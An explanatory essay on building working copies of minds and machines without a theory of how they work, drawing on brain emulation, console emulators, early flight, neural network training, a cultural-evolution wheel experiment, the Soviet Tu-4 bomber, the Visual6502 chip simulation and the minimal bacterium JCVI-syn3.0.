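# Copying a mind without understanding it: when imitation can replace theory in building AI

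## What does it mean to copy a mind without understanding it?

Copying a mind without understanding it means building a machine that does what a brain does by reproducing the brain's parts or behaviour, without first working out why those parts produce thinking. The best-known proposal is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would measure the structure and activity of an entire brain and build a working model from the measurements. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation, even of a worm's brain. Programmers have long done something similar with old video game consoles, though, where the alternative to copying is also easy to see.

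One way to get a Nintendo 64 game from the 1990s running on a modern computer is to work out how the game works. A volunteer group called the Zelda Reverse Engineering Team spent nearly two years turning *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* back into readable C code, according to VGC's *Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled*, and fans had earlier spent two years on *Super Mario 64*. Readable code still has to be adapted to run on another machine. A working PC version of *Super Mario 64* took roughly nine months more, according to Nintendo Life's *Zelda 64's game code has been successfully reverse engineered* (2021).

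The other way is to leave the game alone and write an emulator, a program that makes the new computer behave like the old console. The programmer has to know the console in detail, including what each processor instruction does to the numbers in memory, but can copy the game from the cartridge unchanged without reading its code. If all the instructions work, the game will run, and so will hundreds of others that the programmer may never have opened. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson applies this comparison to brains. The journalist Timothy Lee objects to it, arguing that brains, unlike computers, have no designer.

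### Three ways of copying, two levels of understanding

The Zelda volunteers did reverse engineering, which means working out what each part of a finished system is for and how it works. Copying skips some or all of that work, and there is more than one way to skip it.

*Feature copying* means reproducing some visible or structural features of a working system in the hope that they are the ones that matter. A designer who admired *Super Mario 64* might make a new game with a jumping hero, coins and a castle, and find that it is not fun to play. Artificial neural networks copy the brain in this way, with simple units and adjustable connections roughly modelled on nerve cells, but they have little else in common with it.

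*Part-by-part copying* means reproducing all the relevant parts of a system and their connections, so that the whole works as the original does. An emulator running an original game is one example, and whole brain emulation would be another.

*Behaviour copying* means training or building a system to give the same outputs as the original, whatever happens inside it. For the game, one could record thousands of hours of play, pairing each button press with the picture that followed, and train a program to produce the right picture for any sequence of presses. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, copy human writing in much the same way. Training adjusts them until they are good at predicting the next word of a text.

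Part-by-part copying differs from feature copying in that it includes all the relevant parts, and nobody yet knows which parts of a brain are relevant. A model might have every nerve cell wired correctly but no hormones. It would be a part-by-part copy if hormones made no difference to the behaviour that interests the modeller, and a very elaborate feature copy otherwise. The modeller may find out which it is only by running it.

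There are also two kinds of understanding. *Component-level understanding* is knowing how each kind of part turns its inputs into outputs. *System-level understanding* is knowing why the parts together produce the behaviour of the whole. The emulator's programmer has component-level understanding of the console, such as what its "add" instruction does, but may not know why pressing a certain button makes the hero draw a sword.

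Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the Oxford report that shaped most later discussion, make the same distinction about the brain. A scientist can know how a patch of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is organised and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way. Their example is rhythmic activity. Suppose the brain links the parts of a concept by making groups of cells oscillate in step. A modeller who had never heard of this idea, but who copied the cells and their connections correctly, would still reproduce the oscillations, because they emerge from the low-level properties of the cells.

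When writers speak of copying a brain "without understanding", they nearly always mean without system-level understanding. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the project as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it", where "it" refers to the intelligence, not the nerve cell. Hanson requires engineers to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why this works at higher levels of organisation. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that researchers can understand the brain's components well enough to simulate them accurately. They also expect to need some knowledge of the higher levels, at least to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

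Behaviour copying is the exception. A company can train a language model on human text without knowing anything about neurons, but it has to understand its own training method. Feature copying is unusual in a different way. Whoever picks the features is making a system-level claim, a guess about why the whole works, without a theory to support it.

### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words that are close to synonyms in ordinary speech. Its definitions go back to Sandberg and Bostrom. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causal steps at a chosen level of detail, so it behaves like the original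 for the same reasons. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary, which can pick up the writer's style but not memories the writer never recorded.

Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction in mathematical form. Let the original have a state x, which changes under an input I according to a rule f, and which yields an output O according to a rule g:

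x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A copy has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, whenever it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same series of inputs. It emulates the original if F also equals f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. For example, a program that looks up products in a stored table can simulate a careful schoolchild doing long multiplication. A program that carries digits from column to column, as the child does, emulates the child and still works on numbers beyond the end of the table.

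A copy of a brain probably can't meet this definition strictly. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy and the original diverge, and even three neurons can form a chaotic circuit. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

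Anyone who calls a model an emulation should say what level of detail they mean. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels. Among the least detailed are models of whole brain regions and the links between them. Level 4 is a network of individually firing neurons, level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals within each cell, and level 11 is quantum interactions in and between molecules. A console emulator usually copies what the processor and memory do with stored information and ignores the electronics underneath, although Sandberg and Bostrom point out that it might have to model some of the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect.

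People use these terms inconsistently in borderline cases, even within one project. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, published in October 2025, Schons calls large language models "widely successful brain simulation models". In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, he writes that they are not brain simulators, because their architecture is not the brain's. But in May 2026 he told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, that "in a sense" they are. The reason he gives in the essay is a poor one by his own survey's definition, because a simulation need not share the original's architecture. It would be more exact to call a language model a simulation of human writing, and it is not an emulation on any reading of the term.

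A model can qualify as a brain emulation without being an accurate one. Zanichelli and colleagues call their baseline a *minimal brain emulation*. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of a later edition, lists the requirements: the model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate wiring map, distinguish different types of cell, treat each neuron as at least a simple signalling unit, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. It sets the threshold for "whole brain" at 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume, where the earlier edition required 90 percent of the neurons. A model that meets these requirements has the right kind of internal structure, but how closely its predictions match a real brain is a separate, quantitative question.

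Console emulators have the same problem. Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator* carries an extract explaining that emulators could run Super Nintendo games on a 25 MHz computer in the 1990s, while an accurate emulator may need up to 3 GHz, or 120 times the clock speed. On ZSNES, a popular early emulator, the opening animation of a Zelda game finishes far too soon because the emulated processor runs over 40 percent faster than the real one. ZSNES is still an emulator, and people enjoyed playing games on it.

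Accuracy is also hard to establish. The developer of a rival program, bsnes, wrote on near.sh that testers had gone through every commercially released Super Nintendo game and that he had fixed every bug they found. He declined to call the result perfect, because a fault might lie in some event that no tester had triggered. In a 2020 article that OSNews excerpted, the program's lead coder wrote that the exact timing of the console's video processors was still unsolved after 15 years of work. These difficulties remained even though people designed the console and a programmer can check the program against a real one.

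### What a brain is made of, and what a scan records

A brain copier has to deal mainly with *neurons*, the nerve cells that carry signals. A neuron adds up its inputs and, when they push its voltage past a threshold, fires a *spike*, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its *synapses*, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses it releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with activity, and much of learning seems to depend on this.

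*Neuromodulators*, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often across large groups of cells at once. The same wiring can therefore behave differently in hungry and fed animals. Zanichelli and colleagues say that there are hundreds of known neuromodulatory signals and that researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

A *connectome* is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, a mouse about 70 million neurons, and a human about 86 billion. Scientists have complete connectomes for the worm and the fly. The largest piece of human brain they have imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole brain.

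To make these maps, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope, which can show synapses. Hospital scanners cannot pick out single neurons, let alone single spikes. Software traces every cell through the microscope images, from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map shows the shapes of the cells and the places where they meet.

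The images give little indication of the cells' chemistry, including which neurotransmitter a cell releases, which receptors are on the receiving side of a synapse, and which ion channels (the protein pores that govern how readily a cell fires) the cell has and where. As Schons explains in his essay, the images are greyscale, so scientists can see the cells clearly but cannot easily tell what kind of neuron they are looking at. A newer method called expansion microscopy may help. It swells the tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it lets researchers stain particular proteins.

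A dead brain has no activity, so to find out how neurons behave, researchers have to record from living animals, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. Nobody has recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any species. The closest attempts reached about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish. Recordings and a wiring map rarely come from the same individual, and because mapping destroys the brain, researchers can't measure afterwards what they missed.

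A scan, then, supplies only some of what a part-by-part copy needs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, calls the rest "functionalization", which means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. The memo, drafted with the help of an AI model, argues that these rules and a perfect scan of the particular brain's wiring are useless without each other. Knowing the rules means understanding how the components work, so even the purest form of copying requires some understanding.

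Three questions remain in dispute. Could someone build a working copy of a mind before anyone has a theory of how minds work? If so, what must be true of the original, and of the measurements, for the copying to succeed? And if nobody could explain why the copy worked, how far could anyone predict what it would do or judge whether it was safe to run?

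## Can copying a few features of a working system succeed?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI, wrote several blog posts against feature copying. He mainly criticized the hope that artificial neural networks would become intelligent because the brain is also a network. Neural networks have since gone much further than he expected, but part of his argument still holds, and the histories of flight and of neural networks help show which part.

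### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares a computer chip with an abacus, since both can add. The drops of solder on a circuit board look a little like beads, but that likeness has nothing to do with why the chip adds. It adds because its makers understood addition well enough to prove that their arrangement of transistors would perform it. Yudkowsky doubts that he could make even an abacus without understanding addition, because he would not know which aspects of the beads were important. Someone copying an abacus without that understanding couldn't tell that the number of beads on each wire matters and the colour of the paint doesn't.

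More generally, two things that share one property need not share any other. Earthworms have neurons too, so a machine's likeness to a nervous system is as much a reason to expect an earthworm's intelligence as a human's. Yudkowsky called building a neural network and expecting it to think "science by voodoo doll". He added that the builder would learn little from failure. An engineer whose chip adds 2 and 2 and gets 5 can look for the faulty step, but someone whose brain-like network fails to think can't do the same, because they never had an account of how it was supposed to think.

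Yudkowsky's *Failure by Analogy* (2008) describes when analogies work. Someone who crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably try another log. The same reasoning won't produce a toaster, because the more complex the machine and the less the copier knows about it, the more ways the copy can lack something essential. Mathematicians use analogies all the time, but they can see all the parts of a problem and soon find out whether a method borrowed from a similar problem yields a proof.

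Yudkowsky thought it was possible to build a mind without a theory. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, from December 2008, he lists five ways people hoped to do it, such as buying a supercomputer as fast as the brain or typing in huge numbers of common-sense facts. He concedes that duplicating the brain part by part would eventually succeed, and so would evolving intelligence through simulated natural selection, though he thought the latter might take a computer the size of the Moon. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* that nobody would succeed in designing an AI without being able to explain intelligence to someone who had never heard of a brain. The posts therefore contain a modest claim, that resemblance alone is no reason to expect success, and a bold one, that designers of AI need a theory of intelligence.

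Some readers complained that no serious researcher held the view he was attacking, and he answered with the example of Artificial Development, a project that had raised millions of dollars. Hanson disagreed with him more fundamentally, denying in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that features are "deep" or "surface" in themselves. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which matters if you want to hang them on a wall but not if you have to carry them. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone copying a mind who can't tell which features are relevant to thinking.

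A commenter called derekz made a more useful reply under *Failure by Analogy*, writing that analogies prove nothing but are "great guess generators". Yudkowsky accepted something close to this in *Failure By Affective Analogy*, where he granted that a flying machine with flapping wings had been "worth trying once". If a resemblance is only a source of guesses, its value depends on how many guesses the builder can test.

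### What the aeroplane took from the bird

People who wanted to fly began by copying the most visible part of bird flight, the flapping of wings. In the late fifteenth century, Leonardo da Vinci drew machines with wings that the pilot would flap with his arms and legs, and inventors were still building such machines, called ornithopters, four hundred years later. They copied the outline of the wing and its beat, and some added feathers.

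When a bird flaps, the inner part of its wing mainly holds it up, while the outer part twists on the downstroke and drives it forward. A stiff wing that only moves up and down does neither well, and human muscles are too weak to lift the necessary weight anyway. But machines can fly by flapping, as toy ornithopters driven by twisted rubber bands did in the 1870s. In 1799, the English engineer George Cayley had already proposed using a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust.

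Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied birds closely but also took measurements. He mounted small wings on a rotating arm, recorded the force of the air on them at different angles, and found that a slightly curved surface gives much more lift than a flat one. After publishing his results in 1889, he built gliders and made about 2,000 flights, until a crash killed him in 1896.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Ohio, started from Lilienthal's figures. Engineers of the time calculated the lift L of a wing as

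L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V its speed through the air, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air, and k a constant for air pressure. The Wrights' glider of 1901 produced far less lift than this formula predicted. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings in it, measuring the lift and drag of each shape at a series of angles. They also concluded that the accepted value of k was about 50 percent too high. Their next glider, which they designed from the new figures, flew well, and in December 1903 they flew an aeroplane with an engine. Testing a model wing took minutes and endangered nobody, whereas testing a new glider meant months of work and a risk to the pilot's life.

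Yudkowsky wrote that he was "fairly confident" the Wrights' final calculations did not mention birds. The lift formula supports him, because nothing in it depends on whether a wing looks like a bird's. But the Wrights did not have a full theory. Nobody in 1901 could calculate the lift coefficient, C, from the shape of a wing, so they had to measure it. They had component-level understanding of wings, meaning they knew how much lift each shape would give at each angle but could not explain why.

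The aeroplane kept the bird's curved wing and, in altered form, the twisting of the wingtips that Wilbur Wright had noticed in birds. The Wrights pulled on cables to warp their wings and control roll, and later designers replaced the warping with hinged flaps. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, a forum post that argues that planes are like birds, also notes that bird wings have feathers, fold in the middle and flap, all features that planes dropped. Birds were therefore a good source of guesses. But the curve of a wing looks no more important than its feathers, and it took measurements to find out which mattered.

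Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the progress of AI, attaches less importance to the Wrights' ideas in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He had an assistant collect the power and weight of engines from before and after 1900. The figures show that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He thinks insight and experiment determined who flew first, but engines determined the decade in which it happened. Stronger engines made more designs workable, which made it easier to find one.

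Samuel Langley, the Wrights' main American rival, had an engine with roughly four times the power of theirs for its weight, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River on both of its attempts in late 1903. Kokotajlo accepts that power alone is not enough, and says that an engine a hundred times stronger would not have made Leonardo's machine fly. He calls flight weak evidence about AI, which is fair, since it is a single case and he could not find figures for many of the early engines.

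### What neural networks took from the brain

The basic unit that artificial neural networks borrowed from the nerve cell multiplies each of its inputs x by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A large positive weight corresponds very roughly to a strong synapse that excites the receiving cell, and a negative weight to one that inhibits it.

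AI researchers also borrowed from the visual cortex. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cats' brains that responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small patch of the animal's view. Other cells responded to the same edge anywhere within a somewhat larger patch. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network, the neocognitron, with alternating layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. Each unit took input from only a small patch, and the network applied the same filters all over the image, so it could recognise a shape wherever it appeared. The convolutional networks that later dominated image recognition have the same arrangement.

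The usual training method did not come from the brain. Training starts with random weights. The programmer runs the network on examples and measures how wrong its answers are with a single number, the loss E. Calculus then gives the effect on E of a small increase in each weight, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

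Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this step millions of times is called *gradient descent*. *Backpropagation* calculates all the slopes ∂E/∂w in one sweep from the network's output back to its input. Finding the slopes for a million weights by nudging them one at a time would take about a million runs of the network, while backpropagation finds them all with about as much computation as a few runs.

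Neuroscientists have not found a way for real neurons to send exact error signals backwards through the same connections, as backpropagation does, though some suspect the brain does something with a similar effect. Kokotajlo quotes a friend who thinks learning in the brain is closer to the Hebbian kind, in which cells that are active together strengthen their connections. Fukushima's network did not use backpropagation, but in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a network with a similar layout to read handwritten postcodes.

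The people who train a network choose its layout, its examples and its loss, but they don't choose what each weight will do. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network they had trained to add numbers that wrap round after 112, as hours wrap round after 12 on a clock. When they took the finished network apart, they found that it converted the numbers into waves and combined them using trigonometric identities. Yudkowsky had said that a chip adds because its makers understood addition well enough to prove that it would. This network also added, but its makers worked out how only after they had trained it.

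Such methods took a long time to succeed, mainly because early computers were too slow. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* collects researchers' memories of those years. In one, from a 1981 profile, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky recalls his early idea that a big enough random network "might get lucky" and learn to imagine things. He decided that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, which he couldn't afford. Peter Norvig, who gave up on neural networks in the 1980s, thinks the biggest change between then and when they finally worked was in computing power. By 2026 neural networks could hold long conversations, write working software and prove new mathematical results.

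### Search as a substitute for theory

These results count heavily against Yudkowsky's bold claim that designers of AI need a theory of intelligence. A reader who returned to *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* said that the voodoo-doll passage "has aged poorly". When MinibearRex reposted *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* for discussion in 2012, a commenter had already objected that machine learning routinely produces methods that people don't understand but that outperform the alternatives. Yudkowsky himself has come to describe AI in similar terms. In a 2023 talk he said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, describe such systems as "grown" rather than crafted.

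His modest claim, that resemblance is no reason to expect success, has held up better. A network with random weights already has all the brain-like features it will ever have, including its units, layers and connections, but it can't do anything useful. It becomes capable when training adjusts the weights to predict or classify a lot of data. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also resembles the brain less than Fukushima's network did, yet it is more capable.

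The people Yudkowsky criticised still had a point. The brain shows that some network of simple signalling cells can think, which was a reason to look for intelligence among networks. Anyone who reasoned in 2008 that a large enough artificial network would probably be intelligent too made a better forecast than Yudkowsky did, even if they overlooked the need for training. Hanson did not foresee this either. In *Shared AI Wins* (2008), he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He added in the comments that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans already know, which was more perceptive, since language models do inherit a good deal of it from human writing.

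The builders of neural networks took a few features from the brain, left a very large number of settings open, and had a computer search for settings that worked. This third route succeeded without a faithful copy of the brain or a design that follows from a theory. Yudkowsky had foreseen a version of it, because natural selection is also a search, but he expected it to require a huge amount of computation. Blind trial and error would have required that much, but gradient descent needs far less because it calculates a direction of improvement for every setting at once.

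In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have, by a large margin, been general ones that make use of computation. Michael Nielsen summarises the essay as saying that researchers are always tempted to build expert knowledge into their systems, but brute-force search and learning repeatedly beat those systems. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computing, which researchers tend to treat as fixed for the length of a project. He also advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, which he considers "irredeemably complex", and to build in only methods that can discover such complexity (quoted in the notes *The bitter lesson of AI research*).

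The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days of Sutton's essay that people were still contributing knowledge. Fukushima's repeated filters rely on a human assumption that a cat on the left of a picture looks much like a cat on the right, and without it a network would need far more examples. People also pick the training data and decide what counts as an error. Sutton's lesson therefore holds best where people can state the goal as a number and have plenty of examples. Even there, search replaces only the theory of how the finished system works, and people still have to understand how to search.

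Kokotajlo argues that more computing power lets a builder search through more designs and use larger networks, among which a workable design is easier to find. He adds that evolution would have made the brain complicated and efficient even if a simple, wasteful design could do the same job, so the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI must be equally complicated. This is a good reason not to be discouraged by a long list of things that brains have and computers lack, but it doesn't show which of them can safely be left out.

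### Improving a wheel without understanding it

An experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) suggests that people can also search without much understanding. They asked French university students to speed up a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements.

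Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, and weights that put the centre of mass high up and on the downhill side give it a better start. The two conflict, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin.

The students worked in 14 chains of five people. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. After the attempts, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Between the first and the fifth person, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour. The maximum was about 154, so this was about 70 percent of the possible improvement. Understanding did not measurably improve, as the average test score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first person and 4.47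 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast, and speeds rose at a similar rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only 6 got one that covered both factors, while 32 got one that covered a single factor and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students whose theory covered one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels. A partial theory can hinder a search if it stops people from trying the arrangements that would correct it.

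The students must still have had some useful intuitions that the test did not capture, because they favoured arrangements with the centre of mass in a helpful position. The result on understanding is also less certain than the result on speed. The data from the first 14 chains are compatible with a gain in understanding of up to a quarter of a point per generation. When François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021, they found that understanding rose along with speed. That does not show that the improvement in speed depended on understanding, since people may simply learn from seeing better wheels. So the original experiment is better evidence that a group can improve a device before its members can explain it than that they learn nothing on the way.

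Copying features works when variants are quick to test and success is easy to measure, because testing can then separate the features that matter from those that don't. The wheel met both conditions, since each attempt took little time and a timer showed immediately whether the new arrangement was better than the last. The Wrights' wind tunnel gave them much the same advantages, and a loss function gives them to anyone training a neural network.

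Trial and error also works only if a solution exists. Alchemists could easily mix new substances and check whether the result was gold, but they failed for centuries because no chemical recipe turns lead into gold, and no mixture was measurably closer than another. The builders of neural networks were luckier, because they knew from the brain that networks of some kind can think, and because a slightly better network makes slightly fewer errors. A copier who can make only a few attempts, or who cannot tell whether a small change is an improvement, has to find out in some other way which features to copy, or else copy all of them.

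## When does a complete copy work without a theory of the whole?

Someone who copies every part of a system does not have to guess which features matter, but still has to obtain or imitate each part. People have made more or less complete copies of a bomber, a computer chip and a bacterium, and all three copies worked, though the copiers knew very different amounts about the originals. The engineers who copied the bomber could have designed one themselves, whereas nobody knew the exact function of about a third of the bacterium's genes.

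### A bomber: the Tu-4

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union after raids on Japan. The United States had refused to supply B-29s to its ally, so the Soviets kept these. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them as quickly as possible instead of finishing a comparable bomber of his own. Three of the bombers were fit to fly to Moscow. Maximilian Saukke, the son of an engineer on the project, told a panel covered by CBS News that the team took one apart, used another for test flights and left the third untouched as a model.

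The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories had built 847 by 1952. At an air display in August 1947, Western observers mistook the first three for the missing B-29s, and realised that the Soviets had copied the plane only when a fourth appeared.

Tupolev's engineers knew how aeroplanes fly and how to calculate the strength of a wing, so they understood a good deal about the whole system. Copying spared them thousands of design decisions, such as where to put each rib and cable, because Boeing had already made those decisions and its aircraft flew. They still had to work out how to manufacture the parts, because dismantling an aircraft reveals the shape of each part but not how to make it. Soviet industry had to start producing alloys and other materials that were new to it, and about 900 factories and research institutes took part. *An American in Moscow*, an article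 from the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium, mentions "severe problems" at the many factories, which made everything from the landing gear to the engines.

One problem was the aluminium skin, which was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick on the B-29, while Soviet plants made sheet in metric thicknesses. Rounding up everywhere would have made the bomber heavier, and rounding down would have made it weaker. According to Mike's Research (2023), a personal website, the engineers used a skin that varied between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. The changes in materials forced them to redo much of the engineering, and Soviet officials lowered their strength margins to avoid more redesign. The prototype weighed 340 kilograms more than a B-29, or less than 1 percent.

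The team also replaced some components. The Tu-4 had Soviet cannon in redesigned turrets, a newer radio and a different system for identifying friendly aircraft. Its engines were also Soviet designs, although Ingenium notes that their cylinders resembled those of an American engine that Soviet factories made under licence. A different engine will work if it delivers enough power, fits the wing and isn't too heavy, and Tupolev's engineers could check all three in advance. But engine and propeller failures during testing still led to further changes.

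These replacements disprove the legend that the Tu-4 was an exact copy. In popular versions of the story, workers reproduced even a stray rivet hole or a patch over battle damage. Those details are hard to confirm, but people on the project were afraid to depart from the original. Tupolev's deputy, Leonid Kerber, recalled that engineers needed a high-ranking general's permission to use Soviet parachutes, and the blog Bayou Renaissance Man (2014) describes a fear that someone would report any deviation to the police. Accounts also differ on basic facts. The blog puts the number of detailed drawings at 40,000, while others put it at 105,000. It also says Tupolev decided not to convert the American units to metric, whereas Mike's Research says his team had to convert everything, including the bolts.

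### A chip: the MOS 6502

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I computer, and the Atari games console of the late 1970s used an almost identical version. The Visual6502 project copied the processor from photographs. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how the team dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid and took 72 overlapping pictures through light microscopes. Software and people then traced the wires and transistors, much as neuroscientists trace nerve cells to make a connectome. They found 3,510 transistors of the main type.

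A transistor of this type is a switch with three terminals. A high voltage on one terminal connects the other two, and a low voltage disconnects them. The simulator applies this rule to every transistor to work out the voltage on every wire, and repeats this for each step of the chip's clock. The programmer does not have to say which transistors store numbers and which add them. The simulated chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, though far too slowly for anyone to play them. It simulated 1,000 clock cycles per second, while the processor in a real Atari ran at about 1.2 million.

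The copy worked because the team knew exactly what a transistor does. They also used their knowledge of circuits to fill a gap in the photographs. The images didn't distinguish a second type of transistor, which keeps a wire at a high voltage unless something else pulls it low, so the team inferred 1,018 of these from the pattern of connections. Someone with the same photographs who had never heard of a transistor would have had an accurate wiring diagram but no way to run it.

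Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip as if it were a brain. They could check whether the standard methods of neuroscience led to the right explanation, because engineers already understand this processor at every level. In outline, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits needed to carry it out, for example to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip.

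Neuroscientists often try to work out what a part of the brain does by seeing what goes wrong when it is missing. The equivalent here was to disable each transistor in turn, by leaving it permanently switched on, and see whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 more it stopped only one. These transistors help with simple operations, such as addition, so we can learn little about what a transistor does from which games stop without it. If only *Donkey Kong* stops, that doesn't mean the transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*.

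Recordings of the chip's activity were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, as a cell in the visual system might, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in patches of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were a by-product of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Compressing the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals produced some that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. These matches were real, but they gave little idea of how the chip computes.

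The methods failed partly because each game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so damaging one transistor rarely reveals a single operation. They also didn't account for the chip's levels of organisation, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form adders. Jonas and Kording think that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. They admit that a processor differs from a brain in many ways, and ten seconds of each of three games is a narrow set of experiments. Still, they had a complete wiring diagram, perfect recordings and the power to alter any transistor, which no neuroscientist has for a brain. This let them run the chip, but their methods did not explain how it worked.

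### A cell: JCVI-syn3.0

The researchers who copied the bacterium knew much less about its parts. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made the whole genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides* from synthetic DNA. They put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the control of the new genome. Next they looked for the smallest version of the genome that would still support life.

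*Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes how researchers first designed a reduced genome from what biologists already knew about the genes, but it did not produce a living cell. They then turned to trial and error, inserting pieces of DNA at random places in the genome of living cells to disable genes and see which ones the cells could do without. Of the 901 genes, 432 were dispensable, 240 were essential, and losing any of the rest slowed growth to some degree.

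The result, in 2016, was JCVI-syn3.0, a living cell with 473 genes. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, the researchers could not assign a specific function to 149 of the genes, or even a broad category to 79 of those. They didn't need to know what these genes did, because they had copied each gene's sequence and the cell made the corresponding proteins as it always had.

The figure of 149 may overstate how much is unknown, since *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* points out that a gene with an unfamiliar sequence can still do a familiar job. Biologists have also been learning what more of the genes do. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 15 percent of the genes still have unknown functions, and uses computational methods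 to predict functions for about a quarter of those. But by then the cell had been alive for ten years without depending on any of these discoveries.

The copy's cells took about three hours to double in number, compared with one hour for the original, and many grew into threads or bubbles instead of spheres. The researchers replaced one of the genome's eight segments with a different version. This restored 19 genes and led to a healthier strain, JCVI-syn3A, which doubles in about two hours.

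### The same cell on a computer

A computer model of the cell requires much more knowledge. In a real cell, proteins fold, drift and react on their own, but in a computer they do so only if programmers include rules for it. The first whole-cell model of a bacterium, made in 2012, was of the related *Mycoplasma genitalium*. Markus Covert's team at Stanford went through about 1,000 papers to find out what its genes and proteins do, according to The Scientist's *Modeling the Cell*.

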